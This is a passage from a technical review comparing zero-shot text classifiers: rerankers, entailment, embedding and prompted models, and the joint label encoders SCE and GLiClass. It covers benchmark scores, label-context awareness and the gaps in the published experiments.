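Suppose the bank's message about the vanished top-up gets 5.2 for "yes" and 2.0 for "no" with the label top_up_reverted, and 4.9 and 2.1 with top_up_failed. These invented scores give "yes" probabilities of 0.96 and 0.94. As with an entailment model, each label's probability does not depend on the other label.

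Newer rerankers keep this design. *Yuanbao-Reranker* (2026) uses the same yes-or-no prompt and ranks by z_yes - z_no, which gives the same order as p_k. *Querit-Reranker* (2026) replaces the two words with a small output layer for low and high relevance. Because *Yuanbao-Reranker* scores every candidate separately, its training also compares pairs of candidates, using a teacher model's preferences. This can teach the model to separate similar candidates, but it still processes only one at a time at prediction time.

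A reranker therefore has the same format as an entailment model but scores relevance instead of entailment. Relevance is a looser relation, which may suit classification better. For example, Ma and colleagues' entailment model rejected the label "I want to book a restaurant" for a request that never mentioned a restaurant, though the label is clearly relevant to that request.

### The best model of each kind

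These are macro-F1 scores, averaged over the datasets of each type:

| Kind | Best model | Parameters | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | All 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 8 billion | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Prompted generative model | Mistral-Nemo | 12 billion | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Embedding model | GTE-large | 434 million | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
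| Entailment model | DeBERTa-v3-large | 304 million | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Encoder without further training | BERT-large | 340 million | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The two strongest models are about twenty to forty times the size of the next two, so the table doesn't compare the methods at similar sizes. A 600-million-parameter version of the Qwen reranker scored 0.61, about the same as the best embedding and entailment models.

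The baseline's accuracy depends heavily on the scoring rule. When Aarab compared BERT-large's vectors by cosine, the model got 26% of the AG News stories right, about the same as guessing among four topics. Ma and colleagues' unmodified BERT, which read each story together with each label, did far better on the same dataset. BERT's pretraining had covered the topics, but its vectors did not help match stories to label names.

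The strong models all score around 0.9 or higher on sentiment in Amazon, Yelp and IMDB reviews, so these datasets no longer separate them. Emotion is the hardest type of task, and no model averages more than 0.51. The hardest dataset with many labels is a collection of party manifestos sorted into 56 policy categories, where the best score is 0.33.

Aarab's finding that generative models are particularly good at topics depends on what counts as a topic. Seven of the eleven topic datasets involve a two-way judgement, such as whether a comment is insulting, a post is sexist, or a summary agrees with its source. On these seven, the generative model Mistral-Nemo averages 0.78 and the Qwen reranker 0.70. On the other four, which cover news, forum questions, presidential speeches and manifestos, the reranker averages 0.60 and Mistral-Nemo 0.53. Mistral-Nemo is therefore better than the reranker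 at detecting abuse but worse at sorting texts by subject.

### Three Qwen models with eight billion parameters

Three of the models come from one family and have the same size. Qwen3-Reranker-8B reads the text with one label at a time, Qwen3-8B reads a prompt with all the labels, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B turns text and label into separate vectors. Their macro-F1 scores were:

| Datasets | Reranker | Prompted | Embedding |
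|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Sentiment | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Intent | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Emotion | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| All 22 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Grouping the same scores by the number of labels explains most of the differences:

| Labels | Datasets | Reranker | Prompted | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 datasets, averaged | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 3 to 10 | 4 datasets, averaged | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
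| 21 | Presidential speeches by policy area | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 32 | Emotions in conversations | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 56 | Party manifestos by policy category | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 59 | Commands to a voice assistant | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 77 | BANKING77 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.71 |

The reranker's lead over the prompted model comes almost entirely from the five datasets with 21 or more labels, while its lead over the embedding model comes almost entirely from the two-label datasets.

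The embedding model is about as good as the reranker on the five two-label review datasets. On the other eight two-label datasets, which mostly concern abuse and offence, it averages 0.38 against the reranker's 0.71. The label pairs there include "toxic" and "non-toxic", which differ only by a negation, and cosine similarity handles negation badly. On the dataset of threats, the embedding model chose the right one of two labels for only 30% of the comments.

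The long lists are more relevant to whether a model benefits from reading all the labels together. On the bank's 77 intents, many of them near-duplicates, the reranker and the embedding model score about 0.7 without ever comparing one label with another. The prompted model reads all the labels together, which should help it tell similar ones apart, but it scores 0.39. A classifier can evidently do fairly well on a long list of similar labels without seeing the alternatives. Seeing them may still be useful, since the three models also differ in other ways.

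### Why the comparison is not controlled

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned both the reranker and the embedding model to judge whether a query and a document belong together, using about 7 million labelled pairs and 12 million synthetic ones. Before that, the embedding model trained on about 150 million synthetic pairs, some written to resemble classification. Qwen3-8B is a general-purpose assistant without this training, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.39 on BANKING77 may come from training in matching texts rather than from how the labels are presented.

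The prompt format may also have hurt the generative models' performance. Each option needs a single-token symbol, and the instructions tell the model to answer with "EXACTLY ONE LETTER". There are only 52 upper- and lower-case letters, so with 56, 59 or 77 options, some options need other characters. The models' training data includes many questions with options A to D but probably very few with 77 options.

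Scores for the five largest generative models point the same way. The table averages their macro-F1 over the 13 datasets with two labels and the five with 21 or more:

| Model | Parameters | 2 labels | 21 to 77 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.0 billion | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 0.80 | 0.35 |
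| Mistral-Nemo | 12.2 billion | 0.80 | 0.34 |

The models' performance differs greatly on tasks with two labels and hardly at all on tasks with long lists of labels. If the long lists mainly tested understanding of the labels, the stronger models should have done clearly better there too. A more likely explanation is an obstacle common to all the models, such as the answer format or the length of the list.

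Label order is another possible cause. Aarab runs the generative model once per text, so each text gets only one order of the options. In earlier experiments, order affected the answer most when the best options were close, and long lists contain many close options. Averaging over orders might raise the scores. Letting the model reason before answering might also raise them, but BTZSC doesn't allow it.

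A better test would use one model in both formats. A researcher could prompt Qwen3-8B with a yes-or-no question about each label, without any reranker training, and compare the results with its predictions from the full list. Another option would be to fine-tune two copies of the same model on the same data, one with single labels and the other with whole lists. BTZSC includes neither experiment.

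### Size and speed

Aarab's conference slides present the 0.13 gap between the Qwen reranker and the Qwen embedding model as evidence that architecture matters most when models are equally large. Results for smaller models don't support this as a general rule. At 600 million parameters, the Qwen reranker scores 0.61 and the Qwen embedding model 0.58. Among three models built on ModernBERT-base, an encoder with 149 million parameters, the embedding model scores 0.59, the reranker 0.58 and the entailment model 0.53. Reading text and label together seems to help mainly in large models, although the models in these comparisons also differ in training data.

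The four kinds of model also gain differently from size. Large entailment models score an average of 3.5 points (0.035) higher than their base versions, and models trained on five entailment collections score about 6 points higher than older ones trained on two. Rerankers gain the most at the largest sizes, where going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raises the score from 0.61 to 0.72. The trend is less regular at smaller sizes, where a reranker with 149 million parameters scores 0.58 and one with 560 million scores 0.53.

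Embedding models' scores level off at around 0.6 once the models reach about a hundred million parameters. The 0.6-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen versions have similar overall scores, 0.58 and 0.59, but the larger one did better on the five datasets with long label lists (0.54 against 0.48) and worse on the four datasets of toxic Wikipedia comments (0.36 against 0.51). A developer with many intents would therefore gain from the larger model.

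For generative models, Aarab describes a sharp rise in scores between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Much of that rise comes from differences between developers. Phi-4-mini has nearly as many parameters as Qwen3-4B but scores 0.43, compared with 0.65 for Qwen3-4B, and doubling the size of the Qwen model adds only 0.01. Aarab also concludes that at this scale the quality of the base model and its instruction tuning matters more than the number of parameters.

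Aarab timed each model on a standard test set, then looked for models that were both faster and more accurate than the median. Most were embedding models, and the only comparable reranker was the ModernBERT one. The large generative models were accurate but slow. The case for an embedding model is stronger on the bank's 77 intents than in the overall ranking. Qwen3-Embedding-8B matched the reranker's score on BANKING77's 3,080 test messages with 3,157 passes through the network instead of 237,160. GTE-large, about a twentieth of that model's size, scored 0.63.

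### Does skill at entailment predict skill at classification?

Aarab also tested the models on five entailment datasets, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen entailed pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-entailed pair. AUROC needs no cutoff between "yes" and "no", so it works for cosine similarities as well as probabilities.

Among entailment models, BTZSC scores rose almost linearly with AUROC. Large generative models followed a similar pattern. The trend was weaker among rerankers, several of which classified well despite moderate entailment results. Embedding models all had similar AUROC values, but their classification scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.62.

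The scoring rules suggest why. An entailment model uses the same output for both tasks, so a model that is better at predicting entailment will also be better at predicting whether a text entails "This text is about economy". Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, but entailment is not. For example, "My top-up was reversed" entails "Something happened to my top-up", but not vice versa. If this keeps all embedding models at roughly the same level on entailment, their differences in classification must come from other qualities. Aarab suspects the main one is how well the vectors separate closely related topics. The narrow range of AUROC values would also make a relationship hard to detect.

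Ma and colleagues found entailment accuracy almost useless for choosing a classifier, but they compared five training runs of one model. Aarab compared eleven entailment models of different sizes and designs and averaged each one's results over 22 datasets. The two results are compatible because entailment scores can distinguish a weak entailment model from a strong one without identifying the best of several similar models.

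Aarab describes the rerankers as not explicitly fine-tuned on entailment data. But Zhang and colleagues list natural language inference (entailment) among the supervised training data for the Qwen3 Embedding series. They don't list the rerankers' training data separately, but the Qwen rerankers may have learned some entailment directly.

### What the benchmark can't measure well

Thirteen of the 22 datasets have only two labels, which leaves little label context to use. On the other nine, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen reranker averages 0.62, the embedding model 0.59 and the prompted model 0.48. The embedding model therefore ranks above the prompted model, reversing their order across all 22 datasets. For a developer with more than a handful of labels, the average over these nine datasets is more relevant than the overall average.

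Some of the datasets also share a source. Four contain comments from Wikipedia talk pages, labelled differently in each, and three come from a single collection about social bias. One weakness can therefore lower several of a model's scores, as it did for the Qwen embedding model.

Scores vary widely between datasets. The standard deviation across datasets is 0.19 for the best reranker and 0.25 for Mistral-Nemo, while their averages differ by 0.05. The reranker's lead is fairly consistent, with 14 wins, seven losses and one tie against Mistral-Nemo. On the two-label task of detecting sexist posts, the 600-million-parameter Qwen reranker got only 8% right because it put nearly every post in the rarer class. The larger version got 82%. On the dataset about faithful summaries, the best model in the benchmark scored 0.36, and nearly all the others also scored close to chance.

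Entailment models may be able to perform better than these results suggest. The ones tested were trained only on entailment pairs, without the classification datasets that improved Laurer and colleagues' model, so the plateau that Aarab reports applies to training on entailment pairs alone. Laurer and colleagues' published classifier was trained on BTZSC's datasets, so a fair test of training on both kinds of data would need a separate model for each dataset, trained on all the others.

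### Test data in the training data

Many of the datasets have been public for years. The Rotten Tomatoes reviews date from 2005 and the IMDB reviews from 2011, and copies are easy to find on the web. If a model's training text included the test examples with their labels, a high score might partly reflect memorisation.

Aarab checked the published training data and avoided models documented as having been trained on a BTZSC dataset. This check can miss training data that is not documented. Aarab's overview of training data has the entry "NA" for all seven generative models. For the Qwen rerankers it includes only synthetic data, but Zhang and colleagues also list millions of labelled pairs from public collections, and their list ends in "etc." They do not say which labels appear in their synthetic classification pairs, so some BTZSC labels may not be strictly unseen.

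Contamination could also distort the ranking. Larger models can generally memorise more text, which might account for part of their advantage, though the scores alone don't show how much. A bank could avoid the problem by labelling a few hundred of its own recent messages, which no public model has trained on, and testing the candidates on those.

### Larger models and a second set of tests

BTZSC only includes models with up to 12 billion parameters, because Aarab wanted models fast and cheap enough for routine use. Its best result for label-list prompting therefore applies only to small models that answer without reasoning, and far larger models now exist. Aarab's software package lets anyone run a new model through the same tests and submit the results to a public leaderboard. In Aarab's slides from March 2026, Qwen3-Reranker-8B was still the best model.

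To check that the ranking didn't depend on the choice of datasets, Aarab ran the models on eight English classification tasks from MTEB, a widely used benchmark for embedding models. MTEB normally trains a small classifier on labelled examples, but Aarab tested the models zero-shot. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.69, on a scale from -1 to 1. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so about 85% of the pairs kept their order.

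Three of the eight tasks (BANKING77, IMDB and the voice-assistant intents) are also in BTZSC, so some of the agreement is automatic. Agreement was nearly perfect among the six rerankers and 0.64 among entailment models, but only 0.31 among embedding models, which is too low to rule out chance. BTZSC is therefore a poor guide for choosing between two good embedding models.

Aarab concludes that the findings about the four kinds of model hold on both benchmarks. The top reranker is first on both, with 0.71 on the MTEB tasks. The best embedding models come second on the MTEB tasks, with 0.67 to the best generative models' 0.62, but that order is reversed on BTZSC. BANKING77 and the voice-assistant intents, which both have long label lists, make up a quarter of the MTEB tasks but only an eleventh of BTZSC. On the five MTEB tasks that aren't in BTZSC, Qwen3-8B scores slightly higher than Qwen3-Embedding-8B,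 0.64 to 0.61.

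## Reading the whole label set at once: SCE and GLiClass

The reranker that came first in Aarab's benchmark scores each label independently. Joint label encoders process all the labels together, as label-list prompting does, but generate no text. Their developers expect label-context awareness to improve results, and testing this requires an exact definition of label-context awareness.

### When a score depends on the other labels

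Let s_k(x, T) be the score a classifier gives label t_k for text x when the label set is T. The classifier has label-context awareness if changing the other labels in T can change the difference s_i - s_j between two labels' scores, while the text and the wording of t_i and t_j stay the same. The definition uses the difference because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking and the softmax probabilities unchanged.

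Embedding scoring and pair models don't meet this definition, since they compute each score from the text and one label alone. Turning their scores into probabilities with a softmax doesn't help:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Z and p_j = exp(s_j) / Z, where Z = Σ_k exp(s_k),

p_i / p_j = exp(s_i - s_j).

Adding a third label increases Z, so both probabilities fall, but their ratio stays the same because Z cancels. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019) point out in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation* that a more complex scoring network still has this property, because it processes one option at a time.

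Sometimes the ratio ought to change. Take the text "Cider makers expect a shortage after the April frost" and the labels "Apple" and "Weather". If the other labels are "Google" and "Microsoft", "Apple" means the company and the best label is "Weather". If the other labels are "Banana" and "Cherry", "Apple" means the fruit and fits the text well. With invented scores, a classifier that scores each label separately would give these probabilities:

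| Label | Score | Beside Google and Microsoft | Beside Banana and Cherry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Weather | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Google | 0.0 | 0.08 | not offered |
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 0.08 | not offered |
| Banana | 0.5 | not offered | 0.11 |
| Cherry | 1.0 | not offered | 0.19 |

"Apple" is 2.7 times as likely as "Weather" with either list, so the classifier gives the wrong answer for the first list. Lowering the score for "Apple" below 1.0 would correct that answer but make the answer for the second list wrong.

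Real label sets contain such names. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image classifier CLIP, gives the example of a pet dataset with the class "boxer". The other classes make it clear that this is a dog breed, but an encoder that processes the name alone could just as well represent it as an athlete. CLIP's developers added the missing context to the wording by hand. Together with averaging over several wordings, this raised accuracy by almost 5 points on average across 36 datasets, though better wording also helps for reasons other than resolving ambiguity.

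The bank's two top-up intents are a fairly weak argument for label context. For the message about the vanished money, top_up_failed is a reasonable answer if top_up_reverted isn't on the list and a wrong answer if it is. A pair model that scores top_up_reverted at 0.91 and top_up_failed at 0.88 gets both cases right, because top_up_failed ranks first once top_up_reverted is removed. When a classifier picks a single label, context matters only if a third label should reverse the order of two others, as in the "Apple" example. Context matters more often when a classifier keeps every label above a threshold. With a threshold below 0.88, the classifier would accept both top-up labels unless it gave top_up_failed a lower score when top_up_reverted was on the list.

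Rosenfeld and colleagues, who study how people choose among products, describe two ways to let the set influence the score. In the notation used here, their general form is

s_k = w(T) · φ(t_k, T).

The vector φ(t_k, T) represents the option t_k, and the vector w(T) holds the weights for comparing options. Both depend on the whole option set T. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a large enough model of this form can reproduce any pattern of choices, but a trained model may still ignore the other options.

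### How the Soft Contextualized Encoder works

Maheshwari and Raina's Soft Contextualized Encoder (SCE) has two parts. One is jina-embeddings-v3, an embedding model with 570 million parameters, which they keep frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it. The other is RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT with 110 million parameters, which they train. A text goes through five steps:

1. The embedding model turns the text x into a vector q of 1,024 numbers.
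2. A learned linear map converts it to RoBERTa's width of 768 numbers: q' = Wq + b.
3. Each label is a single token, such as "sports", and RoBERTa's token table supplies its vector h_k.
4. RoBERTa processes the sequence q', h_1, ..., h_K and returns a new vector for each position: e_0 for the text and e_1, ..., e_K for the labels.
5. The score of label k is the dot product s_k = e_0 · e_k, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

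The vector q' is a soft prompt, meaning that it takes the place of a word in the input without corresponding to any actual word. In every layer of RoBERTa, each label attends to the text vector and to all the other labels, and the text vector attends to the labels. The final score therefore has Rosenfeld and colleagues' general form, where the weights e_0 and the option's representation e_k both depend on the whole label set.

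A simplified attention layer shows what this can do for "Apple". Suppose vectors have two numbers, one for how company-like a word is and one for how fruit-like. "Apple" is (1, 1), "Google" and "Microsoft" are both (2, 0), and "Banana" and "Cherry" are both (0, 2). Let the attention weights depend on dot products. The dot product of "Apple" with itself is 2, and so is its dot product with each of the other four labels, so in a list of three labels each gets a weight of one third. The new vector for "Apple" is the weighted average:

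- beside Google and Microsoft: ((1 + 2 + 2)/3, (1 + 0 + 0)/3) = (1.67, 0.33)
- beside Banana and Cherry: ((1 + 0 + 0)/3, (1 + 2 + 2)/3) = (0.33, 1.67)

If the text about cider has the vector (0, 1), "Apple" scores 0.33 with the first list and 1.67 with the second. A label such as "Weather" that scores 1 with both lists would rank above "Apple" with the first and below it with the second. This reversal can't happen when each label is scored separately.

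Unlike pair models, SCE does not let labels attend to the individual words of the text, because it turns the text into a single vector before combining it with any label, as embedding scoring does. The bank's intent names would also be awkward because they are several tokens long. Maheshwari and Raina tested only one-token labels. They suggest averaging the token vectors for longer ones, but then top_up_reverted and top_up_failed would share two of the three words in their averages.

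### Why the order of the labels has no effect

Attention computes a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Ordinary language models capture order by adding a code for each token's position in the sequence, but SCE leaves these codes out.

If a user swaps the first two labels in the list "sports, business, health", each label keeps the same score. The attention weight between any two tokens depends only on their vectors, so each label gets the same weights and the same new vector as before. The rest of each layer processes every token separately. After the last layer, e_0 is therefore unchanged, and the label vectors have changed places but not values. The scores depend only on e_0 and each label vector e_k.

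This guarantee holds for any weights, trained or not, while prompted models only become less sensitive to order as they improve. It also means that SCE would give two labels with the same token identical vectors from start to finish, even with the other labels as context. Such duplicates occur in practice. CLIP's developers found both construction cranes and birds under the name "crane" in ImageNet, a large image collection.

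### Results against other small models

Maheshwari and Raina trained SCE on 16,000 texts from four news collections: BBC News, HuffPost, Microsoft's MIND and the New York Times. During training they randomly replaced the correct label with synonyms so that the model wouldn't memorise the label names. They tested it on new texts from the same collections and on four datasets that were not in the training data: AriseNews (Nigerian news), AG News and MN-DS (other news), and Yahoo Answers (questions from a web forum).

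They compared SCE with three alternatives. Llama-3.2-1B, a small generative model, got a prompt with the text and the list of labels. The embedding model F2LLM compared text and label vectors. They also fine-tuned Llama on the same 16,000 texts with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. They sized these matrices to have 126.8 million numbers, close to the number of parameters that SCE trains. These are accuracies in percent:

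| Dataset | SCE | Llama, prompted | F2LLM | Llama, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AriseNews | 84.7 | 62.9 | 56.4 | 87.9 |
| AG News | 63.2 | 32.1 | 43.3 | 68.7 |
| Yahoo Answers | 44.3 | 19.8 | 31.5 | 48.4 |
| MN-DS | 37.7 | 13.0 | 39.3 | 52.5 |
| BBC (in training) | 94.6 | 55.7 | 52.1 | 97.9 |
| HuffPost (in training) | 75.3 | 30.4 | 51.3 | 78.7 |
| MIND (in training) | 74.8 | 27.8 | 48.6 | 78.2 |
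| New York Times (in training) | 79.5 | 13.7 | 54.2 | 87.4 |

SCE beat the prompted Llama on every dataset and F2LLM on every dataset except MN-DS. Both are weak baselines because neither was trained on news classification, and the prompted Llama did little better than guessing on several datasets. On AG News it scored 32.1%, where guessing would score 25%.

Ma and colleagues' unmodified BERT scored higher than SCE on AG News (78.3%) and Yahoo topics (53.1%) without any task training or label context, even though it is a much older model about the size of SCE's trained part. The comparison is rough because Maheshwari and Raina shortened the labels to single tokens ("Sci/Tech" became "Science") and used a sample of 5,000 Yahoo questions.

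The fine-tuned Llama is the fairest baseline for SCE because it was trained on the same data, and it was more accurate than SCE on all eight datasets. Its lead on the unseen datasets was 3 to 5 points, except on MN-DS, where it was 15. This comparison can't show how much label context helps, because Llama also takes all the labels as input together.

It also isn't clear what Llama learned from fine-tuning, which raised its accuracy on the unseen datasets by 25 to 40 points. Some of that gain may come from learning to begin its answer with one of the listed labels. The prompt asked for a single token in a fixed format, and an untuned model that tends to start with another word may rank the label tokens poorly. Maheshwari and Raina had already rejected the base version of Llama because it gave long answers and ignored the format. Fine-tuning on a different task with the same answer format would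 show how much of the gain came from learning the format.

### What SCE saves

SCE's main advantage over the fine-tuned Llama is that it trains much faster. On the same graphics card, one epoch (one pass through the 16,000 texts) took about 54 minutes for Llama and under 20 seconds for SCE. Llama processes about 225 tokens per text, 140 of which are the fixed instructions, while SCE's trainable part processes about 11, one for the text and ten for the labels.

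The 20 seconds exclude the time the frozen embedding model takes to process every training text once. By Maheshwari and Raina's formulas, that pass takes about nine times as much computation as an epoch of training SCE. With the pass included, the first epoch takes about 5% as much computation as a Llama epoch, and later epochs take about 0.5%.

SCE's advantage is also smaller when the classifier is in use, because each new text must go through the embedding model. By the same formulas, SCE needs about a tenth of Llama's computation per text. This figure matters more than 0.006 for a classifier that trains once and then handles millions of messages.

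### Familiar label names in the unseen datasets

Many labels in the four new datasets that Maheshwari and Raina call unseen also occurred in training, according to the label lists in their appendix. Treating "sport" and "Sports" as the same name, training included all six AriseNews labels and all four AG News labels except "World". The Yahoo labels missing from training are "Society", "Education", "Computers", "Relationships" and "Government". For MN-DS, they are "society", "religion", "war", "education", "environment", "crime" and "disaster".

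| Dataset | Label names also in training | Share of names | SCE accuracy | SCE's lead over F2LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AriseNews | 6 of 6 | 100% | 84.7% | 28.3 points |
| AG News | 3 of 4 | 75% | 63.2% | 19.9 points |
| Yahoo Answers | 5 of 10 | 50% | 44.3% | 12.8 points |
| MN-DS | 5 of 12 | 42% | 37.7% | -1.7 points |

Accuracy falls in the same order as the overlap. Some of this is probably because the datasets differ in difficulty. The two with the least overlap also have the most labels, and Yahoo's forum questions differ from the news stories in the training data. F2LLM, which wasn't trained on these collections, also did worse on Yahoo and MN-DS than on AriseNews. But SCE's lead over F2LLM shrinks in the same order too, and it disappears on MN-DS, where most label names are new. This suggests that much of SCE's advantage comes from labels in its training data.

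The pattern is weak evidence because it comes from only four datasets. The count also leaves out near-synonyms. Training included "tech" and "politics", which are close to Yahoo's "Computers" and "Government", and the random synonyms may have covered more labels.

SCE's overall accuracy on MN-DS, AG News and Yahoo is low enough that it could have got every text with a new label name wrong. MN-DS has 50 test texts for each of its 12 labels, so the five familiar names account for 250 of the 600 texts, or 41.7%, and SCE scored 37.7%. The classes in AG News and Yahoo are about equally large, so familiar names account for about 75% and 50% of the texts, and SCE scored 63.2% and 44.3%. Chao and colleagues' image classifiers failed in this way on unseen species when seen and unseen species were both possible labels.

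SCE probably got some of the new names right, but confirming this would require accuracy for each label, and Maheshwari and Raina give only totals. The fine-tuned Llama got 315 of the 600 MN-DS texts right, so at least 65 of its correct answers were labels whose names were not in the training data.

### No experiment removes the other labels

Crediting SCE's results to label context would require an experiment that removes that context and changes nothing else. A researcher could train the same network on the same data but block attention between labels, so that each label attends only to itself and the text. The network would then have to process the text vector with each label in a separate run. Any drop in accuracy would measure the value of label context.

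Maheshwari and Raina did not run this experiment. Their only ablation (a test that changes one component of a system) replaces SCE with the fine-tuned Llama. The results therefore don't show whether SCE's lead over F2LLM comes from 16,000 labelled news texts, from jina-embeddings-v3 producing better text vectors for this task, or from label context.

SCE also had little need to use the other labels during training. The training data contained only four label sets, and a model could do well on each by learning what "business" or "travel" stories look like. Maheshwari and Raina report that the meaning of one label, "World", did vary between news sources in different regions, and that the model picked up misleading geographical cues. They removed the label from the training data.

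Search researchers have run the missing experiment on documents. *Set-Encoder* (Schlatt, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) is a reranker that scores many passages at once and lets them exchange information. Each passage has its own sequence, which also contains the query and a special token that collects information about the passage. The other sequences can attend to that token. Every sequence uses the same position codes, so the order of the passages has no effect.

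They trained a second reranker in the same way but without the exchange, and compared the two on nDCG@10, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the top ten results are ordered. On four tests, the versions with 330 million parameters scored as follows:

| Test questions and first search step | With exchange | Without exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 questions, keyword search | 0.727 | 0.733 |
| 2020 questions, keyword search | 0.735 | 0.727 |
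| 2019 questions, neural search | 0.789 | 0.765 |
| 2020 questions, neural search | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Each version scored higher twice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Schlatt and colleagues suggest that the exchange was unnecessary because people had judged each passage's relevance independently.

They then changed the task so that the other passages mattered. A good ranking now had to place only one of several near-identical passages near the top. Fine-tuning on this task alone gave the model with the exchange no advantage. The exchange helped only after the model had first trained on spotting duplicated passages, which requires comparing them. On a version of the measure that penalises repetition, the model with the exchange then scored 0.821 and 0.803 on the two sets of questions, against 0.785 and 0.753 for the model without it.

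In classification, unlike in search, the people who label training texts usually choose from a list, so their answers already depend on the alternatives. This favours giving a classifier the whole label set. But the duplicate experiment suggests that a model given the other candidates may not use them unless its training includes cases it can't solve without them. For a classifier, these would be texts whose correct label changes with the list, like the one about cider.

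### GLiClass: text and labels in one sequence

SCE gives its labels only one vector for the text. GLiClass, a family of models from the company Knowledgator, puts the whole text and all the labels into one sequence, so every word can attend to every label. *GLiClass* (Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues, 2025) adapted the design from GLiNER, a model that finds names of people, places and other entities in text.

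For the bank's message, the input would list all the intents, such as "top up reverted" and "top up failed", with a marker before each, and then the message. A transformer processes this sequence once, with attention running among the labels and in both directions between the labels and the message.

The model then pools the output into one vector t for the text, for instance by averaging, and takes the output at each label's marker as that label's vector c_k. The score is either a dot product divided by a constant,

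s_k = (t · c_k) / τ,

or the output of a small network that takes t and c_k together. In the multi-label setting, each score becomes a probability of its own between 0 and 1, and the user sets a threshold. Knowledgator's *GLiClass* model card gives the example "One day I will see the world!" with the labels travel, dreams, sport, science and politics and a threshold of 0.5, which would allow both "travel" and "dreams".

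GLiClass's architecture makes it label-context aware, since every c_k can depend on every other label. Unlike SCE, it uses position codes, so its answer may change when the labels are reordered. Stepanov and colleagues report no test of this, but Laya's sensitivity to label order in *Maya a1* shows that such designs can have this problem.

Other labels can also make predictions worse. According to the model card, users can submit several hypotheses at once for entailment tasks, but the model works best with only one.

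### Training GLiClass to cope with long lists

Stepanov and colleagues trained GLiClass in three stages. Pretraining used 1.2 million examples of text classification, sentiment analysis and entailment. They don't list the datasets or their labels in the paper, so readers can't count the overlap with the test labels, as they can for SCE. A short reinforcement learning stage followed, in which the model made yes-or-no decisions about labels and training reinforced the decisions that earned a high reward. This stage gave small but consistent gains.

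The attention scores after pretraining showed two problems. As the number of labels grew, the markers attended less to the words of the labels. The representation of the text also got worse when a short text came with many labels. The bank's case has both problems, because its 77 intent names take about 270 tokens and the markers add 77 more, while the message has only about 15.

The last stage was meant to correct this. Stepanov and colleagues collected texts ranging from a few words to about a thousand, and had GPT-4o write 50 true and 50 false labels for each. They sampled 2,000 of these texts and used each one twice, the second time with a different number of true and false labels, so that the model would train on both short and long label lists. They also added 2,000 synthetic logic problems, questions that test common sense, and entailment pairs. They found that training on logic and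 entailment improved zero-shot classification as well.

### GLiClass against pair models

Stepanov and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.719 for the largest GLiClass model (439 million parameters) and 0.682 for the best pair model, an entailment model based on DeBERTa-v3-large. The GLiClass average includes a collection of newsgroup posts that the pair models' average leaves out. On the 13 datasets the two averages share, assuming that both use the same spam collection, GLiClass's average is 0.729 and its lead grows from 0.037 to 0.047.

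| Dataset | Labels | GLiClass-large | Pair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 77 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Voice-assistant commands (MASSIVE) | 59 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Presidential speeches | 21 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Voice-assistant commands (Snips) | 7 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| AG News | 4 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 3 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Spam | 2 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 13 shared datasets | | 0.73 | 0.68 |

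GLiClass scored higher on seven datasets and the pair model on six. GLiClass's lead in average score comes entirely from financial news, spam and Snips; on the other ten datasets, both models average about 0.685. On the three datasets with the longest label lists, where reading the labels together should help most, GLiClass averages 0.527 and the pair model 0.529.

The two models have similar sizes and a similar starting point, so this comparison is closer than most in Aarab's benchmark. But their training data differ, and Stepanov and colleagues didn't test GLiClass with attention between labels switched off or report results for the variant they describe with separate encoders for text and labels. The three large wins could therefore come from training data that resembled those tasks.

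Differences in test set-up can change scores by more than these leads. In the paper, the pair model comprehend_it-base scores 0.46 on IMDB film reviews and 0.60 on AG News. In Knowledgator's model card, what appears to be the same model scores 0.90 and 0.80, and its AG News score is higher than that of every GLiClass model listed there.

Model size matters a great deal when the label list is long. On BANKING77, the largest GLiClass model gets an F1 of 0.56, the base model (187 million parameters) gets 0.47, and the smallest (33 million) gets 0.03. Guessing would get about 0.01. With eight labelled examples per intent, the smallest model reached 0.66 and the largest 0.86. The smallest model could therefore learn to tell the intents apart, but it needed examples as well as the list of 77 names.

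These results don't show that the list's length caused the failure, because BANKING77's intents are also unusually similar. Stepanov and colleagues believe length is part of the cause and attribute its effect to how position codes and attention work over long inputs. In Aarab's tests, the embedding model GTE-large, about as large as the biggest GLiClass, scored 0.63 on the same intents without comparing them with each other.

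### Speed as the list grows

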